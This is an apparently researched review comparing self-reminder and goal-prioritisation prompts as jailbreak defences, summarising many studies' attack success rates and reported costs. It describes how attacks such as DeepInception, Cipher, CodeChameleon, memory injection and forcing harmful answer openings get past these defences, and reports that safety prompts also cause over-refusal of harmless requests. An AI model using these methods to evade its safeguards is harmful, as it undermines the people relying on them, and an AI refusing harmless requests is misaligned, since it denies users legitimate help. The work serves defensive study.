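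Even a poor choice among these variants would probably beat the self-reminder, which scored 28.1% and 51.6% on the same two models. However, the researchers varied only their own prompt and compared it with a single, unoptimised self-reminder. Xie and colleagues had found that better wording could substantially improve on the handwritten self-reminder. The variants also kept all the main ingredients of the prompt, so they test its wording but not its design.

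### Four attacks on the priority rule

Zhang and colleagues also wrote four adaptive prompts meant to reverse the ranking. One includes an apology for a "previous oversight", followed by an instruction to prioritise answering the user's questions. The four prompts raised the ASR on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8% across the same families of jailbreak.

The researchers describe this as significant resilience, and 7.8% is still far below the 28.1% success rate of ordinary fixed attacks against the self-reminder. But a few handwritten sentences doubled the number of successful attacks. The paper gives one combined figure for the four prompts, so the most effective one may have succeeded more than 7.8% of the time, and a real attacker would use that one.

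The defence may have been well prepared for this kind of attack, because its harmful example shows the model refusing a user who tells it to ignore an earlier question, which is similar to asking it to reverse the ranking. An attack built on another idea would not resemble the example so closely. Like the two attacks that Xie and colleagues wrote against their own reminder, these four show only that the defence is not easily defeated. The researchers did not run them against the self-reminder, so the test cannot show which defence better resists an attacker who knows about it.

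### Are stronger models easier to defend?

Zhang and colleagues argue from their results that stronger models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks but also easier to defend. They attribute both effects to a better ability to follow instructions, which lets a model carry out complicated attacks as well as apply complicated defences.

The evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable is mixed. Attacks that combine encoding with a handwritten jailbreak had an ASR of 26.7% on GPT-4 and 5.0% on ChatGPT, presumably because GPT-4 was better at decoding them. Larger Vicuna models also had a higher undefended ASR. But across all 50 jailbreaks, GPT-4 had a lower ASR than ChatGPT, and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a much lower one. Better safety training can evidently outweigh the added risk from greater capability.

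The Vicuna models offer the best evidence that stronger models are easier to defend, because they come from one family and differ mainly in size. Goal prioritisation prevented 39% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter model and 72% of those on the 33-billion-parameter model. On the second test set, the figures were 26%, 45% and 65% for the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter models.

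The self-reminder showed no such trend. In the main test, it prevented 24% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the smallest Vicuna model, 20% on the middle one and 17% on the largest. Greater size helped only when the prompt gave the model a rule, examples and an analysis to write. It would be more accurate to claim that larger models make better use of a detailed defence. The smallest Vicuna model seems to have made poor use of it. In the November 2023 results, single-role jailbreaks got past goal prioritisation 81.9% of the time and the self-reminder 73.8% of the time.

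Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both ended below 4% in the main test, while Vicuna-7B ended at 35.0%, a difference that size cannot explain. The Llama-2 chat models had much more safety training than Vicuna and already resisted most attacks on the second test set without any added prompt. They also received their own version of the defence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had extensive safety training too, so their low scores may not reflect greater capability.

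In a much larger comparison, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models with a range of defences and found that smaller open models benefited more than large proprietary ones. The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding arises partly because the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues were more interested in how low the ASR could go than in how far it fell. GPT-4o, which had an ASR below 3% in *PandaGuard* without a defence, can improve by only a few points, whereas a weak model can improve by many and still end up less safe. Capability is also an unreliable guide to how well a particular model will respond. *Break Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a newer attack, found that a goal-prioritisation prompt worked far better on some recent models than on others.

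### How much of the gain comes from ranking?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method's success confirms their hypothesis that jailbreaks work because models are never trained to put one goal first. The prompt experiments do not establish this. Their prompt differs from the self-reminder in its length, examples and written analysis as well as its ranking rule, and any of these could have lowered the ASR.

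The goal-prioritisation prompt also differs from the self-reminder in smaller ways. It explicitly tells the model to refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues' automatically optimised reminder did this too, but their handwritten one did not, so the instruction may help even without a ranking. The required format could also matter, because a model that follows the template begins with its internal thoughts instead of the eager opening that some jailbreaks demand. In one example from the goal-prioritisation paper, a user asked how thieves break into cars. ChatGPT produced the demanded opening both without a defence and with the self-reminder, then refused under goal prioritisation. It gave the user's rude tone as its reason, not the danger of the question. The refusal still counts as a success for the defence under ASR, although the stated reason had little to do with weighing safety against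 helpfulness.

The experiments that removed parts of the prompt do not show how much ranking adds, because they all kept the ranking rule. A direct test would keep the examples and the analysis but replace the rule with the self-reminder's wording. Ranking would add little if the ASR on ChatGPT stayed near 3.6%, but would account for most of the gain if the ASR rose towards 28.1%. Another useful test would compare the rule alone, without examples or analysis, with a self-reminder of similar length. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, although their separate training method, which exposes a model to both orders of priority, is more directly relevant.

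Later researchers have not always used the complete prompt either. The version called "goal priority prompting" in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) leaves out the examples. Results published under the same name may therefore come from prompts with different components.

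## Why does added text change what a model refuses?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the effect of safety prompts. Xie and colleagues thought a reminder reinforces behaviour that safety training has already instilled. Zhang and colleagues thought a prompt settles a conflict between goals that training did not resolve. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of several models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* and concluded that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. These explanations lead to different predictions about which models a prompt will protect and how often it will cause over-refusal.

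### Does a prompt only reinforce safety training?

If a reminder only reinforces trained behaviour, it should do little for a model with little safety training. Vicuna's small gain in the first self-reminder tests fits this prediction, but later results do not.

Zheng and colleagues put 100 plainly harmful questions to eight open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Llama-2 chat and Code Llama had extensive safety training, and most of the others did not. The researchers tried three safety prompts: the official ones for Llama-2 and Mistral, and a shortened Llama-2 prompt. They sampled 20 answers to each question. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of questions each one complied with.

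| Model | No prompt | Llama-2 prompt | Mistral prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67% | 12% | 21% | 29% |

Orca-2 improved greatly without heavy safety training, and even Vicuna complied with far fewer questions. Vicuna's small gain in the earlier tests probably had more to do with the attacks, nearly all of which used a persona, than with its safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the smallest Vicuna model, the self-reminder cut the success rate of machine-searched suffixes from 37.5% to 2.5%, but the rate for multiple-role jailbreaks barely changed, from 87.1% to 87.9%.

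A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible, in which a prompt strengthens whatever tendency to refuse a model already has. None of the eight models complied with every harmful question, so each had some such tendency. Extensive safety training does not seem to be necessary for the prompt to work.

### What is a refusal direction?

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position and in each of its layers. These numbers can serve as coordinates, which makes every hidden state a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look for a signal related to refusal, researchers average the hidden states for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

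candidate direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The result is an arrow from one average to the other, called a refusal direction if pushing hidden states along it makes the model refuse more often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

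In a simplified picture, each request is a dot on a sheet of paper. Dots further to the right are requests that the model registers as more harmful, and higher dots have a stronger refusal signal. The model refuses everything above a horizontal line. Ordinary harmless requests sit at the bottom left and ordinary harmful ones at the top right. A successful jailbreak is a dot on the right that has dropped below the line.

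A prompt that makes refusal generally more likely shifts the model's activations along the refusal direction for every request. One that settles a conflict between goals should cause this shift only for requests the model recognises as harmful. A prompt that helps the model recognise harm would instead make it judge disguised harmful requests as more harmful.

Real models are more complicated than this account. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can produce refusal. The simpler account is still useful for understanding what researchers measured when they added safety prompts.

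### What moved when researchers added safety prompts

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether safety prompts help a model recognise harmful requests or make it refuse more of those it already recognises. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The two sets had the same format and almost the same average length, so neither could easily explain a difference between them.

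The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last position of the input, just before the answer begins, with and without each of the three safety prompts. They then plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most harmful questions from most harmless ones, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. All three prompts moved the points in similar directions, usually at least partly towards the region where the model refused more often. This movement was clearest for harmful questions, but harmless ones also moved that way.

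A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers adjusted the numerical form of the Llama-2 prompt rather than its wording. With the original prompt, the eight models complied with an average of 9.8% of a separate set of harmful requests. This fell only to 7.8% when the researchers adjusted the prompt to separate harmful from harmless questions, but to 1.8% when they adjusted it to change the refusal signal.

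The evidence that prompts raise refusal is stronger than the evidence that they don't help models recognise harm. The harm in these questions was obvious, which left prompts little room to improve recognition, whereas a jailbreak may bury its request in a long story. The researchers tested one kind of jailbreak, a fixed set of suffixes found by search, and the Llama-2 prompt cut average compliance from 54.1% to 13.3%. But the models complied with 49.4% of the same requests without any suffix, so the prompt had little added compliance to counter.

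### Registering harm without refusing

The last position of the input may also be a poor place to measure whether a model recognises harmful requests. In three open chat models, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states at the end of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last position, after the few markers that close the user's turn, grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Zheng and colleagues may therefore have missed some change in how the models represented harmfulness.

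Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals do different things by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering can evidently push a model towards refusing a request without making it treat the request as more harmful.

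Jailbreaks can exploit this separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals. Jailbreak templates and search-generated suffixes generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes led the model to represent a harmful request as harmless.

These results partly fit the idea that a model's goals conflict. If a model detects harm but complies anyway, another goal may have outweighed safety, and a rule that ranks safety first could reverse the outcome. Such a rule should help much less against persuasion that hides the harm, because the model then detects no conflict. The results would look the same if a jailbreak simply weakened refusal and a safety prompt strengthened it again. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence that a ranking rule moves harmful requests towards refusal without moving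 harmless ones, but Zheng and colleagues did not test the goal-prioritisation prompt.

Xie and colleagues' idea that a reminder sets a mode has some indirect support. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that steering two open models towards a compliant persona could stop a refusal signal from producing a refusal. They changed hidden states directly rather than adding text, so it is uncertain whether a reminder works by countering such a persona.

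### Why the first words of an answer matter

Much of a model's safety behaviour depends on how its answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave a Llama-2 chat model 330 harmful instructions, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Such openings can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the instructions. Forcing each answer to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2% and 1%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a model can learn that pattern in pretraining.

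Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained and base versions of each model on the same harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) and much less after that. Standard training gives a model little practice at refusing partway through an answer, because people who write sample answers do not usually start with harmful instructions and then refuse. The model also writes practice answers of its own during training, but once it reliably opens with a refusal, these rarely start with harmful text that the training could penalise. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

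This helps explain how a short prompt can have a large effect. If the prompt gets the model to start refusing in its first few words, the rest of the refusal tends to follow. The prompt stays in the model's input throughout the answer, but it may have much less influence once the model has started a harmful answer.

An attack can also directly target the opening of the model's reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a system prompt designed to make refusal openings more likely. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed suffix from 32% to 13%. They then searched for wordings that would make a compliant opening likely with the system prompt in place. This adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 74% for a search against the undefended model, so the prompt gave no measurable protection against it.

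Different training can make safety behaviour last further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed harmful text between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. Qi and colleagues' finding therefore applies to the usual result of training. A prompt's effect might depend less on the opening of the answer if the model has been trained to recover later.

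### Position and written analysis

In Xie and colleagues' tests, reminders worked best when placed both before and after the user's message, and a reminder only before it worked better than one only after it. Chat models of this kind process text from left to right, so each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. A reminder before the message can therefore influence how the model processes every word of it. A reminder after the message comes too late to do this, but it is closer to the answer, and its hidden states can draw on the whole message.

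Zhao and colleagues' results might seem to support the closing reminder, because they suggest that refusal forms after the user's message. When the researchers removed the markers that normally follow that message, Llama-3's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that the markers that open the assistant's turn carry a much clearer safety signal than the words of the answer. When these markers were inserted partway through a harmful answer, the signal was clearer the further the answer had progressed.

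A closing reminder is ordinary text, though, and the markers come after the message whether the reminder is before or after it. These findings show where refusal forms, but not why ChatGPT responded better to the opening reminder.

When the model writes an analysis first, the answer starts with the model's own judgement of the request, and the final response follows it. If the model has written that the request would break the priority rule, that judgement may work like the refusal openings Qi and colleagues supplied, by making a harmful continuation unlikely.

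Zhang and colleagues suggest that the analysis may also help the model recognise a disguised request. Their experiment without the analysis measured only the final answers, so it cannot separate the two effects.

### Which explanation predicts over-refusal?

The explanation that added text makes a model more likely to refuse any request predicts over-refusal most directly, because harmless requests that the model almost refused before would now be refused. Models that are already cautious should be affected most because they are close to refusing more harmless requests to begin with. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 chat and Code Llama refused more harmless questions than the other models, both with and without a safety prompt. Llama-2 chat's official prompt raised its refusal rate on harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

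If prompts work by reinforcing safety training, they should cause over-refusal only where that training was overcautious. This explanation could also account for the results on Llama-2 chat and Code Llama, so over-refusal does not clearly distinguish it from the explanation that prompts make models refuse more in general.

Settling conflicts between helpfulness and safety should not by itself make a model refuse harmless requests. A question about recycling creates no such conflict, so a refusal would make sense only if the model had mistaken the question for a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues found that when models refused harmless requests, their hidden states at the end of the message still mostly resembled those for other harmless requests. But these models were not using a goal-prioritisation prompt, which has the model write an analysis that might introduce mistakes of its own.

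The best-supported explanation for how short safety prompts work is that they make models refuse more often in general, although the evidence comes from small open models. Some other instructions make refusal less likely. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be unsafe. They gave models labels describing each post and a response protocol developed with clinicians. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 35.3% without this guidance and 1.7% with it.

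Goel and colleagues measured how far the guidance had shifted the hidden states along the refusal direction. Applying that shift without the guidance lowered refusals to 15.2%, and reversing it with the guidance in place raised them to 10.5%. Random shifts of the same size did not reproduce this pattern. But in Llama-3.1-8B, random shifts reduced refusals about as much as the measured shift did, and reversing the measured shift did not restore them.

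The guidance changed the content of the answers as well as the chance of a refusal. A separate model judged 44.7% of Phi-4-mini's original answers to contain at least one risk, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. With the guidance, the figure fell to 2.9%, and it rose only to 3.7% when the researchers reversed the shift.

A safety prompt can also push harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the Llama-2 prompt numerically, training it to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Averaged over the eight models, the adjusted prompt reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

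## Do the reductions hold in independent tests and on newer models?

Xie et al. and Zhang et al. each tested their own defence on models from 2023 and early 2024. Inventors choose the attacks, the wording and the rival defence, so someone with less at stake needs to check their results. The closest thing to such a check is a September 2026 survey by Mia et al., which runs the same tests on 16 existing defences.

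### Nine attacks on Llama 3.1

Mia and colleagues tested the defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They took 50 harmful instructions from the widely used AdvBench collection and tried each one with nine attacks, for a total of 450 attempts per defence. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer gave meaningful help, such as instructions or code, and also checked the verdicts by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack.

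| Attack | Method | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreaks by genetic search | 76% | 20% | 10% |
| CodeChameleon | Scrambles the request and presents it as a coding task | 62% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in layers of fiction | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Another model revises the request along several branches | 40% | 6% | 14% |
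| PAIR | Another model revises the request step by step | 22% | 6% | 8% |
| Jailbroken | Uses attacks from Wei and colleagues' paper | 22% | 0% | 8% |
| ICA | Puts sample harmful answers before the request | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Adds a suffix found by gradient search | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 34.00% | 6.44% | 6.22% |

Without a defence, 153 of the 450 attempts succeeded. With the self-reminder 29 succeeded, and with goal prioritisation 28, so each defence cut successful attacks by about four fifths. The self-reminder did slightly better than in Xie and colleagues' test on ChatGPT. Goal prioritisation did worse than in Zhang and colleagues' main test, where it cut successful attacks on ChatGPT by about 95%, and its advantage over the self-reminder disappeared.

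That doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who also found the two prompts almost equally effective on their smallest models in one of their tests. But a developer with a small open model has little reason to expect the 500-word prompt to work better than the 39-word one.

The tie also depends on the mix of attacks. Against AutoDAN and CodeChameleon, goal prioritisation let through 7 of 100 attempts and the self-reminder let through 19. Against the other seven attacks, goal prioritisation let through 21 of 350 and the self-reminder 10. A test set with more role-play or more coding tasks could easily have shown a clear difference between the two defences. With only 50 requests per attack, some of these differences may also be due to chance.

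Another defence in the same comparison places sample refusals before the request, without a ranking rule or a written analysis. With this defence, the average ASR was 20.22%, so examples alone lowered this model's ASR much less than a plain reminder did.

### How much does a prompt add to the model's own refusals?

Mia and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by its gain over the undefended model. On the nine attacks, that gain was 27.6 percentage points for the self-reminder and 27.8 for goal prioritisation.

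The defended ASR alone can make a prompt look more effective than it is, because including attacks that never work lowers the average. GCG and ICA barely worked on this model even without a defence. Leaving them out raises the undefended average from 34.0% to 43.4% and the defended averages to about 8%. The share of successful attacks that each prompt prevented is about 81% or 82% with or without GCG and ICA.

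The prompts also help less when the model already gives few harmful answers. Mia and colleagues sent the same Llama model 200 harmful requests from the XSTest test set, without any jailbreak. It gave harmful answers to 2.51% without a defence prompt, 2.01% with the self-reminder and none with goal prioritisation. The self-reminder therefore prevented about one harmful answer, compared with 124 jailbreaks in the other test.

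On Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-4B, the plain requests succeeded 3.67% of the time without a defence prompt, 1.01% with the self-reminder and 2.69% with goal prioritisation. These differences come from only a few answers. The researchers ran the nine attacks only on Llama, so the Qwen figures do not measure how well either prompt protects a newer model from jailbreaks.

Some newer models need much less protection. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models with no added defence resist seven families of attack. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 94.57% of the attempts, an ASR of about 5.4%. That is slightly lower than Llama's ASR with either prompt in Mia and colleagues' test, although the two sets of attacks differed.

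Most of the successful attacks on Qwen3.5-9B came from one family, which rewrites a request and nests it in a fictional scenario. This family succeeded 31% of the time, and no other exceeded 4%. A safety prompt could be worth adding to this model if it stopped that attack, but would otherwise be nearly useless. Dang and colleagues did not test self-reminders or goal prioritisation, so whether either would stop it remains an open question. Google's Gemma3-4B, another recent small model, was less resistant and blocked only 42.71% of the attempts.

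*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) compared its own defence with others, including a plain safety prompt. On Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the prompt lowered the average ASR over four attacks only from 17.4% to 15.7%, according to a model judge. This prompt was neither Xie and colleagues' wrapper nor Zhang and colleagues' template, but the result suggests that a safety prompt won't necessarily reproduce the results of 2023.

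### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and attackers have developed jailbreaks that target this stage. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) found that these attacks often had success rates close to 100% against undefended versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

Goal prioritisation cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% for Mousetrap, an attack that embeds a chain of text transformations in the model's reasoning. The same prompt was much less effective against Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which uses a long stretch of harmless reasoning to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The ASR for that attack fell only from 100% to 85%.

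These figures come from researchers promoting a competing defence, which kept every attack's success rate at 15% or less. But a badly built version of the goal-prioritisation prompt would probably not have stopped Mousetrap so thoroughly. The gap between the results for Mousetrap and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is more informative than either figure. It may arise because a goal-prioritisation prompt relies on the model to analyse the request correctly, and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking interferes with the reasoning that this requires.

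Reasoning can also make a safety prompt more effective. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) presents a defence that, much like goal prioritisation, has the model judge a request's safety before answering. With that defence, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 consistently detected the harmful content while reasoning and then refused. The researchers tested only their own prompt on DeepSeek-R1, so this is not evidence for the 2023 defences themselves.

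### Warnings inside very long prompts

Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that uses a long prompt filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. The attack grew steadily more effective as the number of dialogues rose into the hundreds.

Anthropic also tried changing the prompt before it reached the model. One version, which Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* calls the Cautionary Warning Defense, cut the ASR from 61% to 2%. Adding a warning to the prompt is similar to adding a self-reminder, and this is among the largest reductions reported for added text. However, Anthropic, as quoted by DIGIT, said the drop happened "in one case", so it should not be read as a typical result. The test was also not independent, because Anthropic was testing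 its own idea.

Later results for the self-reminder are less favourable. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that the self-reminder helped on Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt contained few sample dialogues, but became less effective as their number increased.

### Models that use tools

Unlike a chatbot, an agent (a model that can call software tools) may do harm before it answers. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) tested whether safety instructions could prevent such harm. One prompt listed ten ways agents fail and told the model to avoid them. A longer version described each failure in more detail and gave examples.

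Neither prompt made weaker agents such as Qwen2.5-7B safer, but stronger ones, including GPT-4o, improved somewhat. Even with the longer prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled fewer than 70% of the cases safely. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that larger Vicuna models make better use of detailed instructions. However, *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) points out that safety has not kept pace with capability.

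Mia and colleagues tested the self-reminder itself on an agent built around Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful multi-step tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm. The percentages they report correspond to whole numbers out of 52 tasks. With no attack and no defence, seven tasks ended in a harmful final answer. The effect of the reminder depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on the agent | Harmful final answers without the reminder | With the reminder |
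|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically | 13 of 52 | 10 of 52 |
| MINJA, which plants instructions in the agent's memory | 9 of 52 | 3 of 52 |
| TRACE, which breaks a harmful task into parts | 6 of 52 | 6 of 52 |

These numbers are small, and the final answers don't show much of the damage. Under MINJA, the reminder cut harmful answers by two thirds, but the share of memory contents judged unsafe stayed at about 93%. Under TRACE, 91% of the agent's plans were unsafe without the reminder and 89% with it. For an agent that can send an email or run a program, an unsafe plan may matter more than a refusal in the final answer. Mia and colleagues did not include goal prioritisation in this part of the study.

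### The judge can change the result

Published figures for these defences vary widely, partly because researchers judge answers in different ways. Some only check for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", while others have a language model assess the answer.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 50 AdvBench requests. When they sent each request to Llama-2-7B once, without a jailbreak, both the phrase check and the model judge gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times and counted it as a success if the judge marked any of the answers as one. The ASR rose to 100% by the phrase check and 50% by the model judge. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

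The gap was even larger when the researchers translated requests into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The phrase check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, and the model judge counted four. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the answer contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

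Nguyen and colleagues found that neither kind of judge was consistently stricter, so readers cannot simply adjust for the choice of judge. A trained classifier gave those translation attacks a much higher ASR than the model judge did, but it labelled none of the DeepInception answers as successes, while the model judge labelled 56 of 150 as successes. The study does not show which judge was right, because it has no independent labels for the individual answers.

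The choice of judge affects estimates of a defence's benefit as well as the ASR of an attack. Hu and Hooi scored every condition with both a phrase check and a model judge. For their plain safety prompt, two of the results were:

| Attack and model | Phrase check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception on Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% → 25.1% | 14.6% → 10.7% |
| FlipAttack on Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 29.1% |

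According to the phrase check, the prompt prevented two thirds of the successful attacks in the first row and hardly any in the second. According to the model judge, it prevented about a quarter in the first row and a third in the second. A paper's conclusion about where the prompt works better would therefore depend on which judge it used.

Phrase checks can also overstate how well safety prompts work. Hu and Hooi's list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "creativity", so a harmful answer that uses either word counts as a refusal. They also note that the method can understate successful attacks when a defence inserts refusal phrases. Goal prioritisation is exposed to this error because its prompt includes a sample refusal.

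### Different defences under the same name

A comparison can also mislead when the "self-reminder" it tests differs from the original method. Xie and colleagues' self-reminder is a fixed wrapper. Hu and Hooi cite them for a baseline called Self-Reminder, but describe a different procedure, in which the model repeatedly reviews its past answers, writes down lessons about safety and carries them into later prompts.

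Both groups tested CodeChameleon on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar undefended ASRs, 58% by Hu and Hooi's model judge and 62% in Mia and colleagues' test. Hu and Hooi's reflection-based procedure lowered the ASR to 40.1%, while Mia and colleagues' self-reminder lowered it to 18%. A reader who compared the two defences by name alone would conclude that the self-reminder had failed to replicate. Hu and Hooi's separate plain safety prompt, which is closer to a self-reminder, left the ASR at 56.8%, so wording probably matters too.

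The goal-prioritisation prompt varies just as much between studies. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reproduces the template with its examples and internal thoughts. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025) adapts it for models that process images, with a new opening and a different harmful example. *Break Me If You Can* uses the name for system instructions placed before the request, and cites a different paper for them. The large differences between models in that study are therefore weak evidence about Zhang and colleagues' complete prompt. Even when a study reproduces the wording faithfully, it may change the placement. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) puts the self-reminder in the system prompt instead of around the user's message.

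Such differences may contribute to the disagreement over which of the two defences is better. In one comparison in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, the average ASR over four attacks was 68% with the self-reminder and 14% with goal prioritisation, whereas Mia and colleagues found a tie. The two papers also used different attacks, and in Mia and colleagues' results the choice of attack alone changed which defence did better.

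### The same attack can differ between studies

Even the undefended figures don't always match. For Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, Mia and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for GCG and 40% for Cipher. Dang and colleagues found that the model blocked 60% of GCG attacks and no Cipher attacks, which implies ASRs of 40% and 100%. Dang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while Mia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. Attacks with the same name can also differ in how long the search runs, which requests they use and how many answers the attacker can choose from.

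Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number of tries can affect which attack appears stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 answers and DeepInception could use one. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, DeepInception led by 50 points.

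All of this affects a prompt's measured gain, because the gain depends on how often attacks succeed without the prompt. In Mia and colleagues' test, both 2023 defences stopped every Cipher attack, which lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. Stopping every attack in Dang and colleagues' test would have lowered it by 100 points.

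## What do these prompts cost in helpfulness, false refusals and computing?

Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, but the developer's software adds the safety prompt to their messages too. These users may get a worse answer or have a harmless request refused, and the developer pays to process the extra text. The size of each effect can differ widely for the same prompt.

### The quality of ordinary answers

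Xie and colleagues ran ChatGPT on twelve standard language tasks with and without the self-reminder. Eight came from GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tests such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other four covered summarising, translating from English to German and answering questions about a passage. Ten of the twelve scores changed by less than two points, some up and some down.

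The largest change was on MNLI, a GLUE task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, or about 77 more mistakes in 2,000 questions. Xie and colleagues think the reminder makes ChatGPT reason more cautiously and so choose "neutral" more often. When they asked for the sentiment of the phrase "a better movie" and let the model answer freely, ChatGPT with the reminder said "positive" but added that it was hard to tell how positive without more context. The same caution may have helped with recognising paraphrases, where the score rose by almost three points.

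Zhang and colleagues used requests closer to everyday chat, 100 from AlpacaEval and 80 from VicunaEval. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model won. With goal prioritisation, GPT-4's own win rate stayed at 98.0% on AlpacaEval and fell from 96.3% to 92.5% on VicunaEval, a difference of three questions. On VicunaEval, Vicuna-7B fell from 72.5% to 50.0% and the smallest Llama-2 chat model from 83.8% to 63.8%.

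Which defence reduced helpfulness more depended on the benchmark. Averaged over the seven models, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 90.1% to 82.0% with the self-reminder and 84.7% with goal prioritisation. On VicunaEval, it fell from 87.5% to 81.6% with the self-reminder and 74.7% with goal prioritisation. These figures probably understate the loss of helpfulness in the strongest models, because GPT-4's answers could get noticeably worse and still beat those of the weak model used for comparison. Directly comparing each model's answers with and without the defence would have been a more sensitive test.

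Zhang and colleagues suspect that shorter answers explain much of the decline in win rates. On VicunaEval, goal prioritisation cut Vicuna-7B's average answer from about 281 words to 199, and the smallest Llama-2 model's from 522 to 231. Some of the decline may come from the scoring, since a judge that favours longer answers would mark down an equally useful short one. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna-13B's win rate fell from 80.0% to 72.5% even though its answers became slightly longer.

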